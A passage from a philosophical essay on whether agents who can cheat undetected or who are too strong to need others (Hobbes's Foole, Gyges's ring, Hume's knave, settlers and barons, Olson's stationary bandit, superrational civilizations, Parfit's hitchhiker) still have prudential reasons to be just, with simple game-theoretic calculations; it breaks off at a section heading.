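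*Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* (Springborg 2010) traces the Foole to the Psalms, where the fool says in his heart that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole also says that there is no justice. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he admits that people make covenants and that breaking them is injustice. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since each man has reason to pursue his own good. He thinks the clearest case is a gain so great that a man can ignore "the power of other men". Most of his examples are about winning kingdoms. In one, an heir murders his father for the crown. Another comes from the jurist Edward Coke, who held that an heir condemned for treason still inherits the crown, and that inheriting it cancels the condemnation.

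Hobbes's Foole has no means of hiding. He hopes that by the time anyone objects, he will have gained too much for their objections to matter. Hobbes answers that a man who breaks his covenants, and so shows that he thinks it reasonable to break them, can stay in society only through the mistakes of those who let him in. Such mistakes happen, but he cannot foresee them and would be foolish to stake his life on them. In Hobbes's view, a rebel who wins a crown has been lucky, and has taught others to take it from him the same way.

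In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who served the king of Lydia. The shepherd is Gyges in some translations and an ancestor of Gyges in others. An earthquake opens the ground, and he climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse inside a hollow bronze horse. At the shepherds' monthly meeting he happens to turn the ring inwards, and the others begin to talk about him as if he had left. He tries it several more times with the same result, then arranges to go to court as a messenger. There he seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

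Glaucon asks us to imagine giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He thinks both would steal from the market, enter any house they liked and free anyone they wanted from prison. He adds that people would publicly praise anyone who never used the ring to do wrong, because they fear suffering injustice, but would privately think him an idiot. Glaucon takes this as proof that people are just only when they have to be. He may be right about what people would do, but it doesn't follow that they would have good reason to do it. Most people would probably read a rival's diary if they found it lying open, but they might still have reason not to.

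The ring also gives the shepherd less than Glaucon claims. Vanderschraaf points out that it makes him invisible but not invulnerable, so a blind assassin with good hearing could still kill him. The shepherd could have used the ring more cautiously by robbing one Lydian after another and never revealing that he had it. Glaucon seems to see that concealment might fail. He gives his perfectly unjust man, who does the worst things and has the best reputation, eloquence, courage, money and friends in case any of his crimes come to light.

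In the conclusion of the *Enquiry*, Hume describes the sensible knave, a more ordinary wrongdoer who has no magic ring. The knave agrees that society could not survive without property and that honesty is usually the best policy. But human affairs are imperfectly run, so he sometimes sees a chance to add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much damage. He thinks the wisest man follows the general rule and "takes advantage of all the exceptions". A solicitor who serves a hundred clients honestly but keeps one legacy that nobody else knows about would be such a knave.

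Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. His main reply is that honest people have a peace of mind they would not trade for money. He also warns, more practically, that knaves intend to cheat moderately and in secret, but then give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation and everybody's trust for good.

David Gauthier (1982) brought these characters together in *Three against Justice*. Replying to his reading of the knave, Baier reports that Gauthier thinks the knave can base his case on Hume's demand that moral theories show that the duties they recommend are in each person's true interest. Baier answers that honest people have a different psychology from the knave's, so it is in their own interest to go on abhorring secret dishonesty. That seems right about honest people, but it gives the knave no reason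 to become honest.

### Why the Foole should usually keep his agreements

The Foole considers one agreement at a time. If the other party has already performed, he only loses by keeping his side. Hobbes replies that the Foole will need people to deal with him again, and Vanderschraaf thinks it most natural to read this reply as an early version of a folk theorem. Folk theorems are results about which outcomes self-interested players can sustain when they play the same game repeatedly. John Nash proved the first one in 1950 but never published it. They are called folk theorems because game theorists discussed some of them informally before anyone had published a proof.

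Suppose that two people get 1 each if they both keep an agreement and 0 each if neither does. Someone who cheats a partner who is keeping it gets 1 + g, where g is the extra gain from cheating. The farmers' payoffs fit this pattern if we halve them, so that mutual help is worth 1 and g is 0.5. Suppose also that everyone else follows what Vanderschraaf calls the Humean strategy, which is to cooperate with anyone who has never cheated a cooperating partner and to refuse to cooperate with anyone who has. The Foole can then be honest and get 1 in every round, or he can cheat now, get 1 + g, and get nothing afterwards. If he expects to play m rounds, including this one, honesty pays when

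m > 1 + g.

For the farmers, m has to be more than 1.5, so one more harvest would be enough.

The number of rounds is usually uncertain. If there is always a probability d that another round will follow, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − d), however many the players have already played. When d is 0.95, they can expect 20 rounds, and the Foole does better to be honest unless g is at least 19. When d is 0.4, as it might be in a community that is about to break up, they can expect fewer than two rounds, and he does better to cheat if g is 1. Hobbes would say this understates what the Foole has to lose, since he thinks a man whom society casts out will die.

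Gregory Kavka supplied the Foole with an objection that Brian Skyrms later refined. Nobody lives long enough to have a million chances to benefit from cooperation, so there is a last possible round. Everyone cheats in that round because nobody has any future cooperation to lose. Since nothing people do in the second-to-last round can change this, they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Skyrms noticed that this argument depends on common knowledge. Everyone has to know that there is a limit and that the others are rational, know that everyone else knows this, and so on. Real communities may well lack such knowledge, which would make it easier for them to cooperate because their members could not complete the argument for cheating.

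Even without a known last round, the folk theorem shows only that honesty can be the best policy, whereas Hobbes wanted to show that it always is. If everybody cheats all the time, nobody gains by becoming the only honest person, so universal cheating is an equilibrium too. In other equilibria, some people exploit others part of the time and do better than they would if everyone were honest. The Foole may not be able to tell which equilibrium he is in. As long as nobody cheats, people who would punish a cheat behave just like people who would cooperate no matter what. If his neighbours would cooperate no matter what, his best policy is to cheat them every time.

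Robert Sugden's work on reciprocity partly answers this. He studied a more forgiving strategy, under which someone who has cheated can regain his good standing by cooperating a certain number of times while others refuse to cooperate with him. Sugden argued that such strategies are likely to evolve in real communities. They also cope better with mistakes. Without forgiveness, cooperation would eventually stop, because everybody cheats sooner or later, if only by accident. If Sugden is right, the Foole should expect his neighbours to punish him, though he could learn how reliably they do so only by living among them.

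Neighbours cannot punish a cheat unless they know who he is. In Michihiro Kandori's model of community enforcement, people carry accurate credentials showing whether they have cheated. In a computer model by Gaylord and D'Andria, agents exchanged blacklists whenever they met, and those who followed the Humean strategy did better over time than those who cheated. The agents in that model never lied, but Vanderschraaf extended it by letting cheats blacklist their victims. The cheats then did better than the honest agents, who had begun to punish the victims. A good liar can therefore escape punishment without Gyges's ring, by making his neighbours look for the wrong person. Vanderschraaf concludes that communities need institutions to keep track of who has cheated, and he gives the example of the credit bureau, which itself depends on accurate reports from lenders.

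### The Invisible Foole

Vanderschraaf then gives the Foole the shepherd's ring, which now also makes its wearer look like somebody else. The Invisible Foole can therefore make an agreement under another man's name, take what the other party gives him, and vanish when it is his turn to perform. No technology hides people this well, but a robber in disguise on a badly lit street or a thief with a stolen credit card number comes close.

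The ring greatly weakens Hobbes's reply. Hobbes said that a man cannot reasonably rely on other people's mistakes, because he cannot foresee them. The Invisible Foole knows what mistake people will make, because he causes it. Plato's claim that injustice corrupts the soul would not persuade him either, since he cares only about goods such as money and other people's labour. To persuade him, a reply has to show that he will lose some of these goods if he cheats.

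Vanderschraaf offers two such replies. The first is that the ring may stop working or get lost. In a community that follows a very forgiving version of Sugden's strategy, a known cheat can make amends by cooperating once while his partner refuses to. If the Invisible Foole cheats there under another man's name, his neighbours punish that man, who then has to make amends for something he did not do. But the community might also have a rule never again to cooperate with anyone it discovers using a ring to cheat. Vanderschraaf thinks it could have good reason for such a harsh rule, since ring-users are dangerous partners and cause others to punish innocent people.

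Vanderschraaf says that if the community is likely enough to discover, in any given round, who has been using the ring, and further rounds are likely enough, an equilibrium exists in which everyone follows these rules and the Invisible Foole does better by keeping his agreements. He refers to an unpublished manuscript for the proof.

### How likely detection has to be

A simplified illustration gives some idea of how high q would have to be. Suppose that the agent always meets honest partners, that another round follows with probability d, and that it gets nothing once its neighbours have found it out. If it complies, it gets 1 in each round and can expect 1/(1 − d) in total. If it cheats in every round, it gets 1 + g each time, but it carries on only if there is another round and nobody has caught it yet. The probability of that is d(1 − q), so its expected total is (1 + g)/(1 − d(1 − q)).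 Compliance is at least as good when

q ≥ g(1 − d)/d.

With g = 1 and d = 0.95, the threshold is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. These values give the agent the following expected totals.

| Chance of detection per round | Cheating every time | Complying every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 20 |
| 5% | 20.5 | 20 |
| 10% | 13.8 | 20 |

An agent that expects to be around for longer has more to lose. If d is 0.99, the threshold falls to about 1%, so a firm that plans to trade for generations should worry about risks of detection that someone about to retire could ignore. Larger gains from cheating raise the threshold. If d stays at 0.95 but g is 5, the chance of detection has to be at least about 26% for compliance to be the better choice.

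Harsher punishment also lowers the threshold. In support of his first reply, Vanderschraaf mentions the Melians' warning that Athens might one day face terrible vengeance. Suppose that detection costs the agent its future income and a further 100, which is five times what it could expect from a lifetime of honest dealing. With g = 1 and d = 0.95, cheating still pays if the chance of detection is below about 0.8%. A harsher penalty would lower this figure further, but if q is zero, no penalty matters, because the agent will never suffer it.

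The same figures raise a problem for Hume's knave, who cheats only now and then. Suppose that q is 1% and that an old theft can come to light at any time. If he steals once and is honest ever after, he can expect 17.8, which is less than the 20 he would get from complete honesty, because the theft could be exposed in any later round but brings no further gain. If he steals every time, he can expect 33.6. So once he has stolen, he has a prudential reason to carry on, and Hume may be right that moderate knaves do not stay moderate. But a hundred thefts are easier to trace than one. If his risk of detection rises quickly enough as he steals more, he may do best to steal only when an opportunity is exceptionally good.

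### When hidden cheating spreads

Socrates never tells Glaucon that the ring might fail, and Vanderschraaf admits that an opponent could think his first reply too easy. In his second reply he therefore grants that nobody will ever discover who the Invisible Foole is, but argues that people who have been cheated may stop cooperating with everyone. In his model, each person starts with the forgiving strategy. Whenever a partner cheats her, there is some chance that she loses patience and never cooperates with anybody again. She then cheats her later partners, and some of them lose patience too. In the end nobody keeps agreements, so the Invisible Foole has nothing left to steal.

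Vanderschraaf says that honesty is again an equilibrium if people are confident enough that there will be further rounds. This applies even to a hidden agent. Others cannot single it out for punishment, but it still depends on their cooperation, and they can withdraw that from everyone without knowing whom to blame. On these assumptions, the agent has not fully escaped the circumstances of justice.

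How much the agent has to fear depends on how fast distrust spreads. Suppose it cheats one person in a city of a million, and one victim in ten gives up cooperating for good. Everyone who gives up then cheats one new partner in each round, and one in ten of those victims gives up too. The number of people who have given up grows by about a tenth per round. After a hundred rounds, only about 1,400 people on average will have given up, and if d is 0.95, the agent has less than a 1% chance of still being there. The damage would come much sooner in a small village, but in a large city the knave would often be right that he could cheat "without causing any considerable breach in the social union".

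Other people's dishonesty weakens the reply further. Any real city has pickpockets and swindlers, and if people reacted to them as they do in the model, cooperation might collapse whatever the Invisible Foole did. He would then have reason to take what he could before it collapsed. If people instead tolerate some cheating, as shops tolerate some shoplifting, he can probably add a little more without changing how anyone behaves. His restraint makes the most difference where hardly anyone else cheats and people quickly stop trusting one another.

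Vanderschraaf himself calls both replies inconclusive. The Invisible Foole has no reason to assume in advance that his neighbours will adopt such harsh strategies, and stories about powerful people who fell and suffered for it are weak evidence that they would. Vanderschraaf claims only that the Invisible Foole can have good prudential reasons to be just if the people around him are punitive enough. If they cannot or will not punish that harshly, cheating with the ring may be the prudent choice.

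### Whether anyone could know that the risk is zero

An agent can profit from cheating without being certain of getting away with it. People often warn would-be cheats that they can never be certain, which is nearly always true but a weaker point than it sounds. Take an otherwise honest agent with d = 0.95 that considers a single theft, and suppose that the theft can come to light only in the round in which it happens. If its neighbours catch it, it loses an average of 19 in future income, so its expected loss from the theft is 19q. The gain is 1, while the expected loss is 0.19 when q is 1% and 0.0019 when q is 0.01%. The agent has a prudential reason not to steal unless q is zero, but when q is this small, the gain easily outweighs that reason.

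A real agent probably could not learn that q is zero. The shepherd tested his ring at a meeting where nobody was looking for a thief, so he learned little about what would happen once people began to search. If the chance of detection were 5% per theft, a thief would still have about a 5% chance of committing 59 thefts without getting caught. To rule out a 0.1% chance of detection with the same confidence, he would need nearly 3,000 successful thefts, and each would expose him to the risk he was trying to measure. Even with a perfect record, he would not know whether new methods of detection could catch him. A murderer in the 1970s could wipe away his fingerprints, but he could not have known that the police would one day identify people from traces of DNA.

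The risk of detection is sometimes very close to zero. Suppose a traveller meets a dying stranger on an empty road and promises to take his savings to his sister. The stranger dies within the hour, and nobody else appears to know about the money. The stranger might have written to his sister about it the day before, but people ignore risks of this size whenever they cross a street, and the traveller could sensibly ignore this one. Any decisive reason he still has to deliver the money must be something other than the risk of being found out.

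Glaucon's question does not require a real ring. He asks what reason a man would have to be just if he were certain never to get caught, so replying that nobody is ever certain does not answer him. A reason that depends on detection also doesn't favour honesty over better concealment. If a bookkeeper leaves a charity's money alone only because an auditor might trace the theft, her fear gives her some reason to stay honest, but also some reason to learn to hide a theft better, since either would remove the danger.

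## Agents too strong or too self-sufficient to need the weak

Few individuals have ever been strong enough to rob their neighbours openly without fearing them, but armies, classes and nations often have been. Philosophers have therefore mostly discussed escape through superior power as a problem about groups.

### Group egoism

Gregory Kavka raised what he called the problem of group egoism in *The Reconciliation Project* (1984), an essay on reconciling morality with self-interest. In *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing* (1998), Christopher Morris explains how the problem arises. Many theories hold that keeping moral rules benefits you because it leads other people to cooperate with you and keep the rules themselves, and everyone needs such cooperation to get by. But nobody needs everybody's cooperation, and the members of a powerful group may need one another without needing the members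 of a weak group.

Suppose a thousand armed settlers live on an island beside two hundred unarmed islanders, who have nothing the settlers want except their land. Each settler has the usual prudential reasons to be honest with other settlers. Hobbes told the Foole that nobody can manage without confederates. This is true of each settler, but his confederates are the other settlers, who may not mind if he cheats an islander out of a farm. If they want land too, they may think better of him for it and shun anyone who takes the islanders' side. A settler can therefore escape the circumstances of justice in his dealings with the islanders while remaining in them with other settlers, whose sanctions may even give him a reason to treat the islanders unjustly.

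Morris connects this with moral standing. A being has moral standing, as the term is used here, if others can owe duties to it, not merely have duties that concern it. Someone who promises a neighbour to water her roses owes this to the neighbour, not to the roses. Morris observes that if reciprocity is the only rational ground for keeping moral rules, moral protection seems to cover only those who could reciprocate. The islanders might still be safe for a while if, for example, a settler had lent them money and wanted it back. But the other settlers would then owe their restraint to the lender, and the islanders would lose their protection once they repaid the loan.

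Morris keeps the approach despite this. He has long thought that the best account of the virtue of justice bases it on mutual advantage, though he grants that the account would require people to revise many of their moral beliefs.

### Who falls outside Gauthier's theory

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that morality consists of constraints that rational people would agree to for mutual advantage. He accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted in Robert Sugden's *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, 2019). Peter Vallentyne's summary of Gauthier's position, quoted in Chad Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022), adds children and future generations. According to Vallentyne, they are not parties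 to the agreement because they offer present, able-bodied adults nothing those adults could not get unilaterally.

On that explanation, a baron has reason to include a blacksmith in the agreement only if he needs the blacksmith's consent. If he can force the blacksmith to work, he doesn't need it, however useful the work is. As the baron grows stronger, more people therefore fall outside the agreement, although they are as skilled and hard-working as before.

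Gauthier does give the weak some protection, because he has the parties bargain from a position in which they already respect certain property rights. Vanderschraaf objects in *Strategic Justice* that a pure theory of mutual advantage cannot assume such rights at the outset, because they are a large part of what the agreement is supposed to produce (quoted in Lina Eriksson, *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, 2022). The baron could likewise ask why, if he can take the blacksmith's tools now, he should bargain as if he couldn't.

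Brian Barry thinks this kind of theory fails as an account of justice. In *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he argues that a much stronger side can dominate instead of cooperating, so an agreement that benefits both sides has to give it at least what domination would. Suppose the settlers could seize 90 of the 100 units the island produces, but would lose 5 in the fighting. They would reject any agreement that gave them less than 85, whatever the islanders needed and however the islanders came to be unarmed. Barry also thinks agreements of this kind are closer to truces, since whichever side gains power has reason to reopen them. If the settlers had only two muskets when they first landed and agreed to an even split, they would have reason to reopen the agreement when the next ship brought more muskets.

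In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan draws a more general contrast between theories on which people can claim justice only if they can contribute, or at least do harm, and theories on which their claims rest on features of their own, such as needs or capacities. On the second, subject-centred kind of theory, the islanders have the same claims after the ship arrives as before.

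Gauthier replies to such criticisms that an unwelcome result does not refute a theory. He recommends "trusting theory rather than intuition" (quoted by Van Schoelandt) and asks what weight moral intuitions can have if morality is to be part of rational choice. This seems partly right, since many people once found it obvious that foreigners and slaves had no claims of justice, and a good theory might have corrected them. But defenders of mutual advantage also appeal to how well it fits familiar practices. Van Schoelandt notes that Vanderschraaf considers it particularly good at explaining the complexity and diversity of actual systems of justice. Anyone who counts this fit in the theory's favour should also accept poor fit as evidence against it.

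Sugden tries to make the result less unwelcome by pointing out that for Hume, justice covers only property, its transfer by consent, and promises, and that people have other obligations which may be just as strict. A father must look after his children, who can do little for him, and Hume says that a rich man has a moral obligation to give part of what he can spare to those in need. Sugden suggests that Hume may have been thinking of the parishes of his time, which were legally required to support the destitute from local property taxes. On this reading, justice and humanity differ in what causes the moral feeling behind them, not in their force. The islanders would then still fall within morality, though outside justice. But the comparison with parish relief is not very reassuring, because nobody can tax the settlers as the parish could tax an unwilling landowner.

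This dispute about what justice is does not settle what reasons the strong have. If Barry is right, settlers who drive the islanders off their land are unjust, but they can still ask, like the member of Foot's club, why they should care. Even if Gauthier is right that the settlers are not unjust, they may have reasons to hold back that he does not count as reasons of justice. The mutual advantage theorist would have a better reply to his critics if he could show that the strong gain something from restraint.

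### Rules that benefit the stronger side

In *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice* (2017), Chrisoula Andreou argues against the assumption that rules of justice are useful only between rough equals. Using an illustration from John Stuart Mill, she argues that rules that restrain people by settling who is entitled to what can benefit everyone, even if the parties are very unequal in power and their ends do not conflict. If justice has a point wherever such rules would be mutually advantageous, the standard list of the circumstances of justice is too demanding.

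Suppose a baron and his villagers all want to get as much grain as possible into a common store before winter. If everybody reaps wherever the crop looks ripest, they get in one another's way and trample what they leave behind. They would bring in more grain under a rule that assigns one field to each household and keeps everyone, including the baron, out of the others. So the baron has a good reason to stay out of the villagers' fields, even though they could not stop him from entering.

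The baron has this reason only because he wants the grain and needs the villagers to reap it. If he hires a hundred reapers from the next valley, he can keep the villagers out of the fields altogether. The example is also unusually easy because everyone wants the same thing, so the baron would gain nothing by breaking the rule once it was in force. If he wants the grain for himself, he can benefit from a rule overall and still do better by breaking it whenever he likes.

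Mutual advantage also leaves largely open how to divide the gain. Suppose that without rules the baron ends up with 60 sacks and the villagers with 10, while an orderly harvest yields 90. A rule that gave the baron 61 sacks and the villagers 29 would benefit both sides, but so would one that gave him 79 and them 11, and the baron is strong enough to choose between them. Andreou's argument does correct Hume's treatment of his weak creatures. It shows that the strong can have a reason to accept some rules even under great inequality, though those rules need not be fair.

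### Sharing with people who cannot contribute

Andreou's argument concerns people whose restraint is worth something to the stronger side. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tries to include people who have nothing to offer. He argues that critics wrongly assume that the theory of mutual advantage has a contribution requirement, under which only those who add to the gains from cooperation are owed a share of them. He thinks the real difficulty for a theory without this requirement may be that it includes too much, since it might require extending the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

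His main evidence is a game that Eriksson describes in detail. In each round, a player meets a different partner. An active player may be a provider, who produces a good, or a recipient, while an inactive player can only receive. If a provider meets an active recipient, he offers a share, and the recipient can accept it or destroy the whole good. If he meets an inactive recipient, he decides how much to give. Players become guilty if they ever offer less than half to an innocent partner. The others then give a guilty player nothing when he is a recipient and destroy his good when he offers a share. Anyone who refuses to help the sick is therefore punished later, including when he falls sick himself.

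Under these rules, equal sharing with every innocent partner can be an equilibrium even if some players are always inactive. Nearly everyone gains because nearly everyone is sometimes inactive. Vanderschraaf also considers a player who meets an inactive partner every time he is a provider. Even this player does better under universal sharing than under sharing only with active partners, provided he is inactive more than about 29% of the time.

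Eriksson replies that this compares universal sharing with the wrong alternative. Contributors would do even better if they shared with people who are temporarily inactive but excluded those who are permanently inactive. As a simplified example, suppose that 90 people can each work four days out of five and produce 10 units each working day, while another 10 can never work. Average output is 720 units a day. The three possible arrangements give a contributor the following amounts.

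| Arrangement | On a working day | On a sick day |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone shares with all 100 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Contributors share with one another | 8 | 8 |

People who fear going hungry may well prefer 7.2 units every day to 10 on some days and nothing on others. But they would rather have 8 units every day, which they can get by excluding the 10 people who never work. They could not do this without knowing who was permanently unable to work, but Eriksson thinks this is usually easy to tell.

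The punishments do not remove the difficulty. As Eriksson points out, suitable punishments can make almost any behaviour in people's interest, which leaves open why self-interested contributors would punish people for refusing to share with those whose exclusion benefits every contributor. She also considers the suggestion that people who seem unable to contribute often could, as when someone who cannot walk may work well in a building with ramps. But the contributors would gain from building the ramps only if the extra work were worth more to them than the ramps cost. Others say that disabled people contribute by loving those who look after them. Eriksson finds this unattractive, because a carer could then mistreat someone who had to make him feel loved in order to eat.

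Van Schoelandt distinguishes the claims that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf answers the first claim with his game. Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection, and says that mutual advantage theorists must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask for.

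The assumptions of Eriksson's game fit an escaped agent less well than they fit the game's contributors. A baron who expects to grow old among people stronger than himself has some reason to support a custom of looking after the weak. But a baron who is never inactive contributes to the scheme without benefiting from it. And if nobody can destroy what he produces, and he doesn't want what others offer, he loses nothing by becoming guilty.

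### The stationary bandit

Even an agent that no one can punish may have reason to leave the weak with something if it lives off what they produce. The economist Mancur Olson described such an agent, the stationary bandit, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Unlike a roving bandit, who takes everything he can carry, a stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he benefits if they keep producing. He takes only part of their output, keeps other bandits away, and may even build roads.

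Suppose that subjects would produce 100 units if the ruler took nothing, and 1 unit less for each percentage point of their output he takes, because they have less reason to work. The table gives the results for three rates of taking.

| Rate | Output | Ruler gets | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The ruler does best with a 50% tax. If he has been taking 90%, he gains 16 units by lowering the tax to 50%, and his subjects gain 24. But if an earlier ruler took only 10%, he gains the same 16 units by raising it to 50%, and his subjects lose 56. His self-interest therefore gives him reason both to refrain from plundering his subjects and to reject a moderate tax.

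The ruler's interest in public works is limited in the same way. Suppose a canal would raise output by 30% whatever share he takes. If he takes 50%, output would rise from 50 to 65 units, and he would get 7.5 of the extra 15. He would build the canal if it cost him 5 units but not if it cost him 10, even though it would produce more than it cost in either case.

Greater power can make him less gentle. If he has enough overseers to force people to work, output may fall by only half a unit for each percentage point he takes. He then does best to take everything, which gives him 50 units and leaves his subjects with nothing. He also has no stake in people who produce nothing, such as the old and the sick, unless neglecting them makes the others work less. If he plans to leave after the harvest, he becomes a roving bandit again and may take the seed corn too.

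Olson's argument supports at most limited taking, and only while the ruler stays in one place and needs willing workers. It gives him some reason to keep his promises about taxes, since farmers will not plant vines if they expect him to seize the first vintage. But if he has promised to take only 10% and finds that they will go on working when he takes 50%, he has a prudential reason to break his word.

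### Fear of someone stronger

The baron may be the strongest man in the valley but not in the country. Power also declines, so he may one day meet someone to whom he is as weak as his villagers are now to him. The Melians gave the Athenians a similar warning.

The risk of meeting someone stronger gives him reason to treat the villagers well only if doing so changes how the stronger party treats him. Suppose he could gain 5 units by robbing them, and he has a 2% chance of meeting someone who could take 500 units from him, an expected loss of 10. Restraint would be worthwhile if it always prevented that loss, but some conquerors would ruin him however he had behaved, and others would leave him alone regardless. If his conduct would change the outcome in only 30% of such meetings, restraint saves him an expected 3 units, which is less than the 5 he would gain by robbing them.

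A conqueror who cares nothing for the villagers also needs some other reason to care how the baron treated them. He might take it as a sign of whether the baron keeps his word, but a strong enough conqueror has little need of the baron's word. He might need the villagers as allies, but then they were not as powerless as they looked. Fear of a conqueror could even lead the baron to treat the villagers worse, since he could spend what he takes from them on higher walls. The Athenians reasoned in much this way when they destroyed Melos to impress their own subjects.

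### Superrational cooperation

Some decision theorists think that the possible existence of stronger agents gives the strong a reason for restraint, even if no stronger agent ever learns of their restraint. Douglas Hofstadter called the underlying idea superrationality in 1983. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains it with a simplified version of Hofstadter's own example. Twenty people who cannot communicate must each choose whether to cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which gives the chooser $5. Each cares only about their own money. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with twenty players. If all defect, each gets $5, and if all cooperate, each gets $38.

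Suppose the participants know that they think about such problems very similarly. If one of them reasons his way to cooperation, the others probably will too. He cannot cause them to cooperate, but his choice is evidence about theirs, and on this view he should choose the action that goes with the better expected result. Unlike cooperation among self-interested people who meet repeatedly, superrational cooperation does not require anyone to observe what others do or reward it afterwards.

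Those who benefit don't have to give anything back, either. In a variant that Oesterheld calls the donation ladder, a long list of similar reasoners each choose between keeping $2 and giving $5 to the next person down. Nobody can do anything for the person above. Someone who doesn't know his place on the list probably has a person above him, and can take his own generosity as evidence that this person will be generous too. Oesterheld applies this to a civilization that finds a far more primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. If the leaders don't know whether a still stronger civilization exists, and think its leaders would reason as they do, they have a reason to leave the weaker one alone.

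Concealment does not remove this self-interested reason. If the civilization destroyed its neighbour in secret, its choice would still be evidence of what stronger civilizations do when they meet weaker ones. It also cannot gain by pretending to be kind, since similar reasoners would then presumably pretend too.

### How similar and how numerous the others must be

The evidence has to be strong enough to justify what an agent gives up by cooperating. Let *r* be the difference that an agent's own cooperation makes to the probability that a similar agent cooperates. If two agents have an 80% chance of making the same choice, whichever choice that is, *r* is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Oesterheld shows that, when two such agents can each help the other, cooperation is worthwhile only if the help each receives is worth more than what it gives up divided by *r*. With these figures, the help has to be worth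 more than five thirds of what the agent gives up.

On the ladder, an agent also has to consider the chance that nobody is above it. If *s* is the probability that somebody is, then giving up $2 to help the agent below pays only if

*s* × *r* × 5 > 2.

If *r* is 0.6, *s* must be more than two thirds, so an agent that thought it had an even chance of being the strongest should keep the $2.

An agent that knows it is the strongest has no reason of this kind, and this can undermine everyone else's reasons. If all the participants know their places, the first keeps the money. The second realizes this and keeps his, the third does the same, and so on down the list. This resembles Kavka's argument that cheating in a known last round spreads back to the beginning. Oesterheld thinks that participants could avoid this result by acting as they would have committed to act before learning their places.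 He also suggests that civilizations might hide from one another partly so that none discovers it is the strongest. But Oesterheld accepts that an agent does better by defecting if it has already made that discovery and made no such commitment.

The superrational argument requires agents to be similar in whatever leads them to cooperate. A civilization that spares its neighbour for superrational reasons gains no evidence about what a stronger one will do if that one's leaders find superrationality ridiculous. Oesterheld also allows superrational cooperators to leave out anyone who does not cooperate superrationally, because each cooperator knows that this rule will never exclude him. The argument would then protect a weak civilization of decision theorists but not infants, most animals or people who had never heard of the idea. Narrower exclusions are risky. If the baron spares only people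 with at least a tenth of his strength, he should expect stronger agents to draw similar lines, and he may fall below one.

Many philosophers reject the whole approach because it treats evidence of a good result as a reason to act. Oesterheld discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, because a gene that causes abscesses also makes people like gum. Chewing protects people whether or not they have the gene. Among those with it, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, compared with 8% and 11% among those without it. It would be foolish to give up gum just to get the good news that one probably lacks the gene, and a critic will say that sparing the weak to get good news about the strong is no better.

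Oesterheld answers that the cases differ because the gene causes both the chewing and the disease, whereas two agents who reason in the same way reach the same conclusion as a matter of logic, like two calculators given the same sum. This is persuasive for exact copies. It is much less clear how far two civilizations that merely resemble each other reason in the same way, and Oesterheld says there is no agreed theory for measuring such correlations.

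Oesterheld relies on large numbers to make up for weak correlations. If the universe contains a billion agents whose choices are linked with ours, and our cooperation makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more of them to do so. But this helps only an agent with aims that distant strangers could serve, such as reducing suffering everywhere. The baron wants to keep his own castle, which depends on what nearby armies do, so cooperative barons in other galaxies can't help him. Oesterheld thinks that superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, where there are fewer agents and ordinary reasons for cooperating generally matter more.

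### An agent that needs nothing from anyone

A wholly self-sufficient agent wants nothing from the weak, neither their labour nor their restraint, so mutual rules bring it no advantage of the kind Andreou describes. If it will never be sick or dependent, it has no use for the insurance in Vanderschraaf's game. Unlike the stationary bandit, it does not live off anyone's output. It may still fear a stronger agent or, if it is superrational, hope that such an agent would spare it, but only if it thinks one may exist.

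Self-sufficiency can make the weak safer, because an agent that wants nothing from them has no motive to rob or enslave them. But they may still be in its way. While the stationary bandit lived off his farmers' harvests, he wanted them alive and at work. If he discovers a silver mine that foreign miners can run, he no longer needs the farmers, and if the silver runs under their fields, he has a reason to drive them out. If there is little silver, even a weak reason would be enough to make him leave them alone, but that reason could not depend on what the farmers could do for him or to him.

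## Agents who have already received what they bargained for

An agent that needs nothing from anyone now may have got help earlier by promising something in return. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a traveller whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, but he cannot pay her until they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls never self-denying, meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would not pay. She can see this, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

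Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The traveller would have done better to be trustworthy, that is, disposed to keep his promises even when keeping them is worse for him, because the driver would then have believed him.

If the driver takes the hitchhiker home, he escapes the circumstances of justice when he arrives. Suppose he will never need her again and nobody else knows about his promise. Then fear of detection or of a stronger enemy gives him no reason to pay. But he would not be home if she had judged in the desert that he wouldn't pay, and several philosophers think this gives him a reason to pay her now.

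### How well the driver has to judge him

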